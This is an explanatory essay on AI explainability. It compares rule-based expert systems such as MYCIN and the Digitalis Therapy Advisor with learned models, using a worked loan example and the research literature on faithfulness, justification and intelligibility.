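# From intelligible rule-based systems to transparent AI: which goals carry over to systems that learn, and which problems are new

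## The claim that transparent AI inherits the goals of intelligible systems

A rule-based system is a computer program that makes decisions by following if-then rules written by people. *Asking ‘Why’ in AI* (Preece, 2018) dates the classical period of artificial intelligence (AI) from the 1970s to the early 1990s. During that period, researchers worked largely with rules and other written symbols, and built expert systems, programs that applied a specialist's knowledge to a task such as medical diagnosis. Most AI systems in use today are learning systems, programs whose decision procedure a computer has fitted to data, usually records of past cases and their outcomes.

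Users and developers of the older rule-based programs wanted them to be intelligible. A system is intelligible if its users can understand and predict it, either because its workings are open to them or because it comes with explanations. Machine learning made this harder to achieve. According to *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), it gives better and more precise results than software with hardcoded rules in numerous domains, but even experts often struggle to understand how it arrives at them.

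### One loan, decided twice

A fictitious applicant for a bank loan earns 2,500 a month, pays 1,100 of that on existing debts, has made one late payment in the past year and has held her accounts for four years on average.

In the rule-based version, the bank's credit officers have written three rules: refuse anyone with three or more late payments in the past year, refuse anyone whose debt payments exceed 40 per cent of income, and otherwise grant the loan. The applicant's debt payments take 44 per cent of her income, so the bank refuses. The program can keep a trace, a record of the steps it took to reach this result, which here is one line: "debt ratio 0.44, above 0.40, refuse". From the trace, she can work out that she would get the loan if she cut her payments to 1,000 a month. She can also ask whoever wrote the rule why the limit is 40 per cent. A good answer would be a justification,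 meaning the reason why the rule is sound and not just the fact that the program used it.

In the learned version, the bank takes its records of past loans, marks which borrowers defaulted, and has a computer search for the weights that best fit those outcomes. One common form is logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and turns the sum into a probability. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its credit models this way and cites interpretability as a motive, as Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, reports. Suppose the fitting gives

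$$z = -4 + 5\,(\text{debt ratio}) + 0.6\,(\text{late payments}) - 0.1\,(\text{account age in years}), \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $p$ is the estimated probability of default, and the bank refuses anyone above 15 per cent. For this applicant $z = -4 + 2.2 + 0.6 - 0.4 = -1.6$, which makes $p$ about 17 per cent, and the bank refuses her again. If she cuts her payments to 1,000 a month, $z$ falls to $-1.8$ and $p$ to about 14 per cent, and she gets the loan.

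To her, the two versions are much alike. She can follow either one and see what would have changed the result. In the learned version, the bank chose the inputs and the 15 per cent limit, but nobody decided that the debt ratio should count for 5, so there is no author to ask about it. That number fitted the bank's past borrowers best because of who they were and how the bank treated them.

A neural network is a learned model made of layers of weighted connections, often millions of them. If one replaces the formula, a technician can still print every weight, but Preece describes such a set of weights as "unlikely to be informative to anyone".

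Whether a person can follow a procedure therefore doesn't depend on where it came from. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) presents a model that predicts whether someone will be arrested again from three if-then rules about age and past crimes. The model looks like a rule of thumb that someone made up without data, but an algorithm learned it from data. It is as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool widely used in American courts that needs more than 130 inputs. Conversely, Lipton argues that rule-based systems are not intrinsically interpretable, because an unwieldy list of rules can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Some of the difficulty that people blame on learning is thus due to the size of the system.

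### The claim and its hedges

In *A Survey of Evaluation Methods and Measures for Interpretable Machine Learning*, Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan (2018) reviewed research on how to design and test explanations of AI systems. A table in the fourth section of the survey's final version (August 2020) lists the field's terms, some under intelligible systems and others under transparent AI. Transparent AI gives information about how it reaches its decisions, and they treat it as the AI-based class of intelligible systems. They therefore argue that the properties and goals already established for intelligible systems are "ideally transferable" to transparent AI. But they add that complex machine learning raises issues, including fairness, that were "not necessarily problematic" in rule-based systems.

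Both phrases are weaker than they first appear. "Ideally" makes the first half a statement about what designers should aim for, so no failed system could refute it. "Not necessarily" allows that some rule-based programs did have a fairness problem. One unfair set of written rules would therefore not refute the second half, though many would make the contrast rather uninteresting. Two stronger claims are more worth testing: that designers can still meet the old goals once a system learns, and that fairness became a problem because systems began to learn.

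Under intelligible systems, Mohseni and colleagues list understandability and predictability as the desired properties, and trustworthiness, reliability and safety as the outcomes they should produce. Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, define predictability in usable terms by calling a model intelligible to the degree that a person can predict how a change to an input will change the output. This is a weaker requirement than being able to compute the output. For example, the loan applicant may know that paying off debt will help her without being able to work out $p$.

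The outcomes are harder to define, especially trust. Lipton points out that if trust only means confidence that a model performs well, a sufficiently accurate model warrants it and nobody needs to understand how the model works. Weld and Bansal cite Koehler's finding that merely presenting an explanation for a proposition makes people think it more likely to be true. A designer could therefore raise trust with bad explanations. The goal has to be trust that the system deserves, which is much harder to measure.

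The table lists interpretability, explainability, accountability and fairness under transparent AI, but they are not all the same kind of thing. The first two are ways of making a system understandable. Accountability concerns the organisation that runs the system and must answer for it. Fairness concerns the results, so a bank could publish its loan formula in full and still treat one group of applicants badly.

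The word "established" also needs qualifying. The literature that Mohseni and colleagues cite for intelligible systems starts in 2001, with Bellotti and Edwards on context-aware systems, which act on what they sense of their users' surroundings. It includes Weld and Bansal's article, which is mostly about machine learning, and no papers on expert systems. Some of the goals said to carry over to learning systems were therefore written with those systems already in mind, so it is less notable that they carry over. The older history does partly support the claim, though. Preece finds that, from the start, developers wanted explanations to help them debug programs, and users wanted them as assurance that they could trust the output.

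The claim depends on how these terms are related, and other papers relate them differently. Graziani, Dutkiewicz and colleagues (2022), in *A global taxonomy of interpretable AI*, collected definitions from the machine-learning literature and found that some authors equate "interpretable" with "explainable", but more distinguish them. Vaughan and Wallach, in *A Human-Centered Agenda for Intelligible Machine Learning*, follow a European Commission expert group in making intelligibility one component of transparency, alongside documentation and openness about a system's use and limits. This reverses the order in Mohseni and colleagues, so transparent AI could not inherit goals by being a kind of intelligible system. *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (2019) includes in its definition of transparent AI the requirement that a system's design and decisions be justifiable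 and non-discriminatory. Under that definition, fairness is part of transparency and could hardly be an additional problem that arises later.

### What belonging to the class can deliver

If a system belongs to a class, we can infer that it has the features common to every member, but not those that the older members shared only because of how people built them.

Goals that rest on what people need carry over to systems that learn. Zhou and Danks (2020), in *Different “Intelligibility” for Different Folks*, argue that intelligibility has value only as far as it helps people reach their goals, and they sort people by those goals. Someone affected by a decision usually controls, at most, the inputs, and so needs to know which different inputs would have led to a different result. Someone who uses the system needs to know what its output means and under which conditions it performs acceptably.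 Engineers need to know the inner workings because they have to change them. What the affected person needs to know does not depend on those inner workings. In Zhou and Danks's example, one can know how the output of a system that computes $x^2 - y^2$ depends on $x$ and $y$ without knowing which of the infinitely many possible algorithms it uses. Likewise, the loan applicant needs the same information whether credit officers wrote the limit or a computer fitted the weights. Engineers still need to know the inner workings of a system that learns, but the information that would meet this need is different.

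The premise has a gap, however, because Mohseni and colleagues define transparent AI by the information it gives and intelligible systems by what users can understand and predict. Users can be given complete and correct information and still not understand the system. Vaughan and Wallach describe an experiment they ran with Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others that shows how this happens. Lay participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. The model used either two features or eight, and participants saw it either as a black box or as a linear formula with visible weights. The inputs and predictions on the screen were the same in every condition. For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price.

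People who saw the open two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions, so openness did make the model more predictable. But it did not lead them to follow the model more closely in ordinary cases, where doing so would have helped. It also made them worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, probably because the display gave them too much information. A transparent AI system is therefore intelligible only if its users can understand and use the information it shows, and someone has to test whether they can.

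Other features of rule-based systems did depend on how people built them. Each rule had an author, and experts had written its conditions in the vocabulary of their field. A weight in a neural network has neither feature, and meeting the definition of an intelligible system would not supply them.

Fairness is harder to classify. If a credit officer writes a rule refusing everyone from certain districts, others can read the rule and somebody is responsible for it. A learning system can reach the same result without anyone having decided on it. Weld and Bansal explain that inputs often correlate with one another and that a learning algorithm extracts as much signal as possible from the ones it has, so it indirectly models features that its designers left out. An input that carries information about a protected trait such as ethnicity or sex is a proxy for that trait. In the loan formula, account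 age may show who immigrated recently, and through that something about ethnicity. A written rule demanding ten years of accounts would use the same proxy, but with learning, nobody needs to have chosen it. The definitions don't settle whether this makes unfairness a new problem or an old one that is harder to spot.

### Goals, questions, methods and assurance

At least four things could be transferable from rule-based systems to systems that learn: the goals, the questions that users ask, the methods of answering them, and the assurance that an answer is faithful, meaning that it matches what the system computed. Some of these may transfer without the others.

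The questions follow the goals closely. Mohseni and colleagues describe several types of question that recur in the research. The refused applicant might ask why the bank turned her down, why it did not approve her, what would happen if she owed less, or how she could get approved. None of these questions refers to rules or weights, and she could ask a human loan officer any of them.

The methods, unlike the goals, depend on the procedure being an interpretable model, one simple enough in form for a person to follow directly. For the three written rules, printing the trace answers the first question. For the logistic formula, the bank can list what each term contributed. Lipton distinguishes three levels at which a model can be interpretable. A person may be able to run through the whole calculation (simulatability), each part may have a meaning of its own (decomposability), or the training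 procedure may have known properties, such as always settling on the same solution (algorithmic transparency). The loan formula meets all three. Researchers still sort models by these levels, as in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which nonetheless calls interpretability an ill-defined concept.

A neural network needs a post-hoc explanation instead, which is an account of a decision that a separate method produces after the model has made it. One such method, LIME, would make many slightly altered copies of the woman's application, record the network's answer to each, fit a small weighted formula to those answers, and present the weights as the reasons for her refusal.

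Preece observes that this distinction between transparency and post-hoc explanation was absent in the classical era, because people saw algorithmic transparency as achievable for the systems of that time. MYCIN, a medical expert system of the 1970s, answered questions by showing the rules it had used. The answers might be long or hard to follow, but nobody had to ask whether they described some other procedure. The method itself provided that assurance, which may be why it never appeared on the list of goals.

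Rudin argues that post-hoc explanations cannot be completely faithful to the original model. If an explanation matched the model completely, it would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. So the explanation must be wrong somewhere, and the user doesn't know where. Graziani and colleagues use "fidelity" for how often a simple model agrees with the complex one, but two models can agree often and still reach their outputs for different reasons. Rudin's example is a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data, so an explanation that cites race could reproduce the predictions fairly accurately while naming an input that the model never used.

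Weld and Bansal reply by proposing interactive explanations, in which users ask for more detail until they are satisfied. But satisfaction is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful, because Weld and Bansal also report that the mere presence of an explanation can persuade people. Preece, drawing on Lipton, replies that people also explain their own classifications after the fact, so demanding full transparency would hold machines to a higher standard than humans. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands perfection, but it doesn't support the claim that the goals carry over, because that claim compares systems that learn with written rules, which did meet the standard.

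Rudin's argument is also limited to approximations that stand in for a whole model, and some questions can be answered without one. To learn what would have happened if the applicant had owed 100 less a month, the bank can change that number and run the network again. The answer is exact for that change and that version of the model, however many weights the network has. The bank can't answer "Why did you refuse me?" this way. The three rules could have given her a faithful answer to both questions, but with the network she can count on one only for the first.

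## MYCIN: a medical program that could answer why and how

The trace for the rule-based loan decision is one line long, but a conclusion in MYCIN could depend on a chain of rules. MYCIN was a medical expert system with about 500 rules, built by researchers at Stanford University in the 1970s. It advised physicians on severe infections of the blood and on meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. Physicians often have to treat these infections before a laboratory has identified the organism, so MYCIN estimated which organisms were likely and recommended drugs that would work against them. The main source on MYCIN's explanations is a 1984 book of papers edited by two of its developers, Bruce Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe, so most of the evidence about those explanations comes from the people who built the system.

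*The Evolution of MYCIN’s Rule Form* reports that before using rules, the team tried a network of concepts joined by labelled links, but found it hard to turn a page of a medical textbook into one. Asking the specialists to tell everything they knew was useless, because they weren't used to dissecting their own reasoning. When the team discussed difficult patients with them and pressed them to justify each decision, the specialists gave separate facts that could each become a rule. They could then read and criticise the rules one at a time.

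### From a goal back to a question

Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* gives a typical rule in both code and English: if an organism is gram-negative (it does not hold the dye in a standard laboratory stain) and rod-shaped, and grows without oxygen, then there is evidence of strength 0.6 that it is the bacterium Bacteroides.

MYCIN applied its rules by backward chaining, starting from a goal and working back to the facts that would settle it. To identify an organism, for example, the program retrieved every rule whose conclusion concerned the organism's identity and checked each rule's conditions. If a condition depended on something not yet established, such as whether the organism needed oxygen, that became a subgoal with its own list of rules. When no rule could settle a subgoal, the program printed a question for the physician. If the physician didn't know the answer, the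 program skipped the rule that depended on it and tried the others. A consultation usually took 50 or 60 questions.

Few medical rules hold without exception, so each rule and each fact carried a certainty factor, a number from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). A rule was only as strong as its least certain condition. If that condition stood at 0.8, the Bacteroides rule contributed 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. When two rules supported the same conclusion with strengths $X$ and $Y$, the program combined them as

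$$X + Y(1 - X).$$

Support of 0.7 and 0.4 thus gives 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.82. The second rule removes 40 per cent of the doubt that the first one left, and the result is the same in either order. For one positive and one negative factor the formula was

$$\frac{X + Y}{1 - \min(|X|, |Y|)},$$

so a third rule with a factor of −0.5 would bring 0.82 down to 0.32 / 0.5 = 0.64.

*Uncertainty and Evidential Support* explains why the team adopted the second formula. Under the first, the program added up the evidence for and against a conclusion and subtracted one total from the other. Eight or nine supporting rules might bring a conclusion to 0.999, and a single opposing rule of strength 0.8 would then cut it to 0.199. MYCIN ignored findings below 0.2. With the second formula, the result was about 0.99.

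Someone had chosen each of these numbers, unlike the weight of 5 in the learned loan formula, but their meaning was less clear. A few came from published statistics on disease. Most combined how likely a conclusion was with how dangerous it would be to overlook. In a burned patient, for instance, the specialists gave extra weight to Pseudomonas, a bacterium that often kills and resists most common antibiotics. A low factor could also mean that a rule's author had doubts about it. A physician who saw "0.6" on the screen therefore could not tell how much of it reflected likelihood and how much reflected danger. This may have mattered little for the advice. William Clancey, then a student on the project, tested how sensitive the program was to the factors, and the team concluded that the program did not depend on their exact values.

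### What a physician got for typing WHY or HOW

Instead of answering a question from MYCIN, the physician could type WHY. Scott, Clancey and colleagues reproduce a consultation in *Methods for Generating Explanations* in which question 15 was whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. In reply to WHY, the program displayed its current goal, finding the category of the organism, and the rule it was trying to apply, rule 37. It separated the rule's settled conditions from the one still open. The organism was gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen. If the patient had caught the infection outside hospital, there would be evidence of 0.8 that the organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes E. coli.

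A second WHY moved one level up the chain of goals. The program needed the category to apply rule 3, which would help identify the organism. In a consultation that van Melle reproduces, MYCIN asked whether someone had added penicillinase, an enzyme that breaks down penicillin, to a blood culture. In response to three WHYs, it explained that it needed the answer to judge whether the organism was a contaminant, then whether it was causing significant disease, and finally whether it required treatment.

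HOW went in the opposite direction, from a conclusion down to its support. The physician typed HOW and the number of a line on the screen. For the finding that the organism could live with or without oxygen, the program listed rule 27, which had given a certainty factor of 0.8 to that conclusion and 0.2 to the alternative that the organism could live only without oxygen. For the gram stain, the program answered that the physician had entered it at question 11. Every chain of HOW questions ended in rules or in information from the user.

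Both commands used the history tree, a record that the program built during the consultation. The tree stored each goal, the rules and questions the program had tried for it, whether each rule had succeeded and, if not, which condition had failed.

Physicians could also type questions in ordinary English, including why MYCIN had *not* reached a conclusion. When asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, for example, the program searched its rule base for rules that could have concluded streptococcus, because the history tree alone could not account for rules that had never come up. It found one, rule 33, which did not apply because it required a round organism and this one was a rod.

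The program handled English crudely, matching each question against a dictionary of about 1,400 words and some 50 patterns. It did not keep track of the conversation, so users had to spell out every question in full. When the team later reviewed the program's poor answers, they found that some simple questions could mean four or five different things, depending on what the user already knew.

### Why the trace matched the computation

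Each of MYCIN's rules was a short piece of code in the programming language LISP. The program ran this code to make its inferences and also generated the English version of the rule from it. Scott and colleagues explain that the rules used only about 60 building blocks, each with a template for turning it into words. If a specialist changed a condition in a rule, the program's behaviour and its explanation changed together, so nobody had to update a separate description.

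The trace was therefore faithful by construction. Rudin argued that an explanation that matched a model completely would make the model redundant. This doesn't apply to a trace, which exactly reproduces only part of the model, the few rules that mattered for one patient. The written reasoning of a language model is not guaranteed to be faithful in this way.

Even in MYCIN, the guarantee covered only the rules, not the interpreter, the part of the program that decided which rules to try and when. Scott and colleagues did not try to make the explanation program read the interpreter's code. Instead, programmers wrote a separate routine for each type of question, using what they knew about how the interpreter worked. When MYCIN printed that it had never tried a rule because one condition was already false, the text of the rule was exact, but a programmer had written the explanation of why the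 interpreter skipped it. If someone had changed the interpreter without updating the routine, the answer would have been wrong.

### From debugging command to selling point

Explanation in MYCIN began as a tool for finding errors. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* recounts that Shortliffe added a RULE command, which displayed in LISP the rule behind the current question. At its weekly meetings, the group realised that showing the rule in English would partly justify the question to a physician, so they wrote templates to translate the rules. When the first journal article on MYCIN appeared in 1973, this was the only kind of explanation the program could give.

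In the same year Gorry, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published an essay about his own group's program for diagnosing kidney failure. The program made good decisions, but he argued that experts could only use and improve such a program if it explained its reasons in terms a physician could understand. The Stanford group agreed, and saw that RULE fell short of this. Over the next two years Randall Davis turned RULE into WHY and added the history tree and HOW.

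The developers' own accounts differ somewhat on how early explanation became a goal. *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* lists seven requirements for a medical advice program and says that they largely account for the choice of rules. One requirement is that the program explain its advice well enough for the physician to decide whether to follow it. But the list dates from 1974, after the first article. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* calls it misleading to treat explanation as a primary focus of the original design, and its authors could no longer recall when the idea first came up. The second account seems more plausible because it fits the dates and is less flattering to the developers.

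If so, the method helped to produce the goal, because the rules already existed and were easy to translate, and the group then saw other uses for the display. Developers of a neural network can adopt the same goal, but they have nothing comparable that is ready to print.

MYCIN's developers assumed from early on that physicians would reject advice that came without reasons. Teach and Shortliffe later tested this assumption in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* by surveying 146 physicians. Of these, 85 had signed up for a course on medical computing at Stanford in 1980. The other 61 were among 149 Stanford faculty and affiliated local physicians who received the questionnaire. On three scales, the physicians indicated which of eight uses of computers in medicine they would accept, how likely they thought 17 possible effects of advice programs were, and how important they considered 15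 demands on such programs, from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important).

Explanation ranked first among the 15 demands, with an average of 1.42, followed by portability and flexibility at 1.14. The demands that a program never make an error in planning treatment and never make an incorrect diagnosis ranked thirteenth (−0.25) and fourteenth (−0.45). The order barely differed among 29 non-physicians on the course, and it stayed the same when half of the course's participants answered again afterwards.

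The survey shows that these physicians said they wanted explanations, but not that they cared more about explanations than about accuracy. The accuracy items were about perfect performance, which no human consultant offers either, and nobody asked the physicians to choose between a good program without explanations and a worse one with them. More than half of the sample had also chosen to attend a course taught by people who built such programs. The survey doesn't show whether the physicians would have used explanations well. In Vaughan and Wallach's experiment, an open model made people worse at catching large mistakes.

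### How good the advice was

An explanation can make bad advice persuasive, so the quality of MYCIN's advice needed a separate test. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, by Yu, Fagan and colleagues, describes a test on meningitis cases, first reported in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1979. A physician who didn't know MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult cases from the records of a county hospital. Each case had ten prescriptions: MYCIN's, the treatment the patient had actually received, and one each from five Stanford specialists in infectious diseases, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. The human prescribers had no time limit and could consult any reference work.

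Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions. They saw the prescriptions in random order and a standard format, and didn't know that one of the prescribers was a computer program. Each prescriber received 80 ratings.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable", out of 80 | Per cent |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 | 65 |
| Best-rated Stanford specialist | 50 | 62.5 |
| Average of the five specialists | 44.4 | 55.5 |
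| Treatment actually given | 46 | 57.5 |
| Resident | 36 | 45 |
| Medical student | 24 | 30 |

MYCIN also covered every treatable organism, while the student failed to do so in three cases. In the three cases where MYCIN did not get majority approval from the evaluators, it had prescribed penicillin, and at least half of them preferred other drugs or a combination.

The study can't show that MYCIN was better than the best specialists, because it covered only ten cases and MYCIN led the top specialist by just two ratings in 80. But it is decent evidence that a program made of written rules could match them in a narrow field. Everyone scored low, with specialists rejecting nearly half of what other specialists prescribed, so there was no agreed right answer against which a physician could simply check the program.

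However, the study did not test the explanations. The evaluators never saw any, because blinding required every prescription to look alike. The team had planned to try MYCIN on hospital wards but never did, and it stopped work on the program's medical knowledge in 1978. So neither the survey nor the evaluation measured whether WHY and HOW helped physicians accept good advice or reject bad advice.

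MYCIN performed well and could explain its reasoning, but that was not enough to win users. *Major Lessons from This Work* says it was naive of the team to expect that good performance would lead to adoption. Physicians had to type dozens of answers, some already stored on other computers in the same building, and the machines that could run MYCIN were too expensive for a hospital ward.

### The part that would not go into rules

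The prescriptions that the evaluators rated came from the one part of MYCIN that the team never managed to write entirely as rules. Once the program had a list of likely organisms, it had to choose drugs. Four organisms might each have a different best drug, but a patient should usually get no more than two drugs. Comparing whole combinations was awkward to express in separate if-then rules, so the team wrote this step directly in LISP. As a result, MYCIN could not explain its choice of drugs in the way it explained its diagnoses.

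Clancey's *Details of the Revised Therapy Algorithm* describes how the team kept patching this code for special cases until they lost track of how a change would affect the output. Although people had written every line, its logic became "too confusing to explain easily".

Clancey started again with a three-step algorithm. First, it sorted the drugs for each organism into first, second and third choices, using rules about factors such as resistance. Then it proposed combinations in a fixed order of preference: one first-choice drug, two first-choice drugs, one first and one second choice, one first and one third choice, and so on. Finally, it checked that the drugs in each combination covered all of the most likely organisms, belonged to different classes and suited the patient's age, allergies and other conditions. It recommended the first combination that passed.

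The code recorded a note at each decision, and the explanation program assembled these notes into an answer. If a physician asked why MYCIN had recommended chloramphenicol for E. coli, the screen showed that the drug was a standard treatment for that organism in meningitis, that the organism was sensitive to it, that nothing in the patient's condition ruled it out, and that it was part of the smallest combination of drugs that covered all the organisms being treated. Physicians could also enter their own prescription and have the program compare it with MYCIN's.

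So a program can be explainable without consisting of rules, provided that someone designs its steps to be ones a physician would recognise. But there is less assurance that the explanation matches what the program did. A printed rule is what the program actually ran. A note is extra output that a programmer has added, and it matches the computation only if the programmer put it in the right place.

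### Whether 500 rules are intelligible

Even where MYCIN did use rules, its traces worked best on easy cases. Preece points out that a trace becomes harder to follow as the chain of rules grows, and that MYCIN's chains were mostly short because it searched a small field. He adds that HOW did little to help developers with the hard errors, which came from complex and unexpected interactions between rules.

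Certainty factors can produce such an interaction. Suppose a specialist believes that any one of three signs gives support of 0.5 for a disease, and that seeing more than one adds nothing. MYCIN's format encouraged authors to split an "or" like this into separate rules. For a patient with all three signs, a single rule would give 0.5, but three rules would give 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. A HOW answer would list the three rules, and the specialist would agree with each one, because the mistake is in how they combine, which no rule states. MYCIN could also count overlapping evidence twice. For example, a high fever and a high white cell count both indicate how severe an infection is. Nothing in the program prevented this double counting, so the physicians who wrote and reviewed the rules had to notice the overlap themselves.

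Interactions between rules quickly become harder to track as a rule base grows. As MYCIN grew from 200 rules in 1975 to about 500 later, the number of pairs that could interact rose from about 20,000 to about 125,000, and some interactions involve more than two rules. The team put one person in charge of keeping the rules consistent and wrote software to look for gaps and conflicts. But *Major Lessons from This Work* concludes that the best test of a rule base was to run it on cases, which is also how developers test a system that has learned from data. These checks still missed some problems. The computer scientist John McCarthy once mischievously told MYCIN that a culture came from the amniotic fluid of a male patient, and the program accepted the answer and continued.

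MYCIN's size also affected its explanations. A physician could ask how MYCIN decides in general, rather than for a particular patient, that an organism might be Pseudomonas. Because several rules led to that conclusion, the program first printed a summary that software had generated from them, which listed the site of the culture, the gram stain and the shape of the organism as the factors they generally used. It then offered to list the rules themselves. The summary was true of most of the rules but not necessarily all. MYCIN thus already gave approximate explanations of the kind that Rudin criticises, although its users could then read the exact rules.

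People asked the developers why they didn't at least publish the rules for physicians and students. The developers answered that this would not help, because the rules were "not readable as text". The factors that mattered in a rule were not separated from those that only set the context. Many rules also omitted the causal links between their conditions and conclusion, a gap that Clancey examined in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*. The order in which the program pursued its goals amounted to a diagnostic strategy, but this strategy was never made explicit in the rules.

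The 500 rules were too many for anyone to take in by reading, as Lipton's point about unwieldy lists would suggest. They made sense mainly when the program had picked out the few relevant to one patient.

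## The Digitalis Therapy Advisor and XPLAIN: why a trace is not a justification

A person can understand every word of a MYCIN rule without knowing why the rule is true. William Clancey noticed this in April 1975, three months after he joined the project, when he wrote an essay about a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to young children. He recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993) that he couldn't see why the rule was correct. MYCIN could print the rule and accurately report that it had used it, but it couldn't explain why the rule was correct.

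*Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) gives the missing steps. Tetracycline collects in a child's growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. Physicians consider this undesirable, so they avoid the drug. The rule contains only the condition that the patient is under eight and the conclusion that tetracycline should not be given.

The specialists had not been careless. When the team asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed, the physicians often couldn't, or answered slowly and tentatively. The intermediate steps in the reasoning are the same for every child, so an expert doesn't go through them when treating a patient, and a program can prescribe correctly without them.

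The gap became a practical problem when Clancey built GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. Knowing the reason for a rule helps a student remember it and recognize when to break it. If an infection might kill a child, stained teeth may be acceptable, but only someone who knows the rule's purpose can see that. Reasons also help with unforeseen cases. The fungus Coccidioides once caused meningitis in the San Francisco Bay Area among people who had not been to the San Joaquin Valley, where patients normally caught it. Winds had carried the fungus to them. A physician who understands how the disease spreads can make sense of such a case, but MYCIN had only its rules, without the reasons behind them.

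### Support, structure and strategy

Clancey sorted what the rules left out into three kinds of knowledge and illustrated them with MYCIN's rule 543. If a patient with bacterial meningitis is taking corticosteroids, the rule gives some evidence for three bacteria, the most likely being E. coli at 0.4. Support knowledge explains why the rule holds. Steroids weaken the immune response, so bacteria that normally live harmlessly in the body can cause an infection. Structural knowledge consists of the categories that organise the facts. Taking steroids is one way of being a "compromised host", a patient with weakened defences, and the three bacteria belong to a group of unusual causes of meningitis. Strategic knowledge is the plan for the order in which to consider things, such as common causes before unusual ones.

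MYCIN used some of this knowledge without labelling it. For instance, the rule about alcoholism first checks that the patient is over 17. The rule's author added this condition to stop the program from asking whether a child drinks, not because age is evidence for any bacterium here. But a WHY answer listed it beside the medical conditions without distinguishing it from them. When a physician wondered why MYCIN had asked one question before another, there was often no reason except that somebody had entered one rule before the other.

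An explanation that draws on support knowledge, unlike a trace, has no obvious place to stop. One can explain the tetracycline rule all the way down to chemical bonding. Clancey suggests that an explanation satisfies people once it reaches a concept they already have, and that most need only hear that the drug discolours teeth. *Explanatory Power for Medical Expert Systems* (Wallis and Shortliffe, 1981) describes a prototype with an adjustable stopping point. The prototype rated each concept in a causal chain for complexity, and users rated their own expertise from 1 to 10. Someone at level 3 who asked how an overactive parathyroid gland causes kidney stones learned only that it raises the calcium in the blood. If they asked for more detail, the program added the breakdown of bone and the calcium in the urine.

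A satisfying reason can also be false. Medical students long learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis because "bacteria eat glucose". Biological research has discredited this explanation, though Clancey still considers it a useful way to remember the rule. A trace only has to match what the program did, but a justification also has to be right about the world, which can't be checked from the program's records alone.

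Clancey and Letsinger rebuilt MYCIN's rule base as NEOMYCIN, which stated the structure and strategy separately. One of its general rules reads "If there are unusual causes, then pursue them", and the program finds those causes in a hierarchy of diseases. It could therefore connect a question to a plan that a physician would recognise. The old rules had been written only a few years earlier and their original authors were still available, but the team needed many hours with them to work out what each condition had been for.

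For the support knowledge, Clancey wrote a small program that restated MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in the usual course of an infection. In this account, alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and also weakens the patient's defences. Clancey advised against having the program diagnose from these causal steps directly, because physicians usually can't observe them. They often work out where an organism entered the body only after they have the diagnosis. The reasons behind the rules therefore had to be different from the diagnostic procedure, and a system that gave both needed some link between them.

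### One question about calcium

William Swartout, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found a way to make that link. His test case was the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a program by Pauker, Silverman and Gorry, the same Gorry whose 1973 essay had called for programs that explain themselves. Digitalis is a group of drugs that strengthen and steady the heartbeat. An effective dose is close to a toxic one, and some patients are more sensitive than others, so the program checked for factors that increase sensitivity, such as high blood calcium, and lowered the dose if it found any.

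In the spring of 1979, Swartout had medical students and fellows run the program and ask questions aloud, which he answered himself. Some wanted to know how it calculated a figure. Others didn't understand its questions, including one who could not tell whether "stable" kidney function included function that was stable but abnormal. Users also asked for justifications. One asked why the program recommended temporarily reducing the dose. Swartout could explain that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis, but the program could not.

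*Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) gives an example of the Digitalis Therapy Advisor's explanations. When the program asked for the patient's calcium level and the physician typed "why?", it replied that its top goal was to begin therapy, that one step in this was to check sensitivities, and that it was now checking the sensitivity due to calcium. This was true, but a physician could have guessed most of it from the question. Printing the code would have added that the program multiplied the dose by 0.75 if calcium was above 10. It would also have shown lines that updated lists of "reasons of reduction", which the computer needed for its records but which would only puzzle a physician. The code did not contain the fact that calcium affects the heart. Swartout compares this to a cake recipe, which a cook can follow successfully without knowing what the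 baking powder does.

Reasons added by hand could stop matching the code, so Swartout built XPLAIN, a system that wrote the digitalis program and recorded how it did so. It started from two bodies of knowledge. The domain model held facts about causes. For example, high calcium, low potassium and more digitalis each increase automaticity, which means that other parts of the heart are more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker. Increased automaticity can in turn lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disorder of the heartbeat. The domain principles were general methods for deciding what to do, with blanks to be filled in. One principle for anticipating a drug's toxicity was roughly that if a finding and a high level of the drug can both cause the same dangerous change, the dose should be reduced when the patient has that finding.

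XPLAIN began with the goal "administer digitalis" and split it into narrower goals, one of which was to anticipate toxicity. For that goal it selected the principle above, searched the domain model for anything that fitted the blanks, and found high calcium and low potassium. It filled in the method once for each, then split the two resulting steps further until it reached operations simple enough for the computer to run. The result was a tree with the general goal at the top and the finished program at the bottom.

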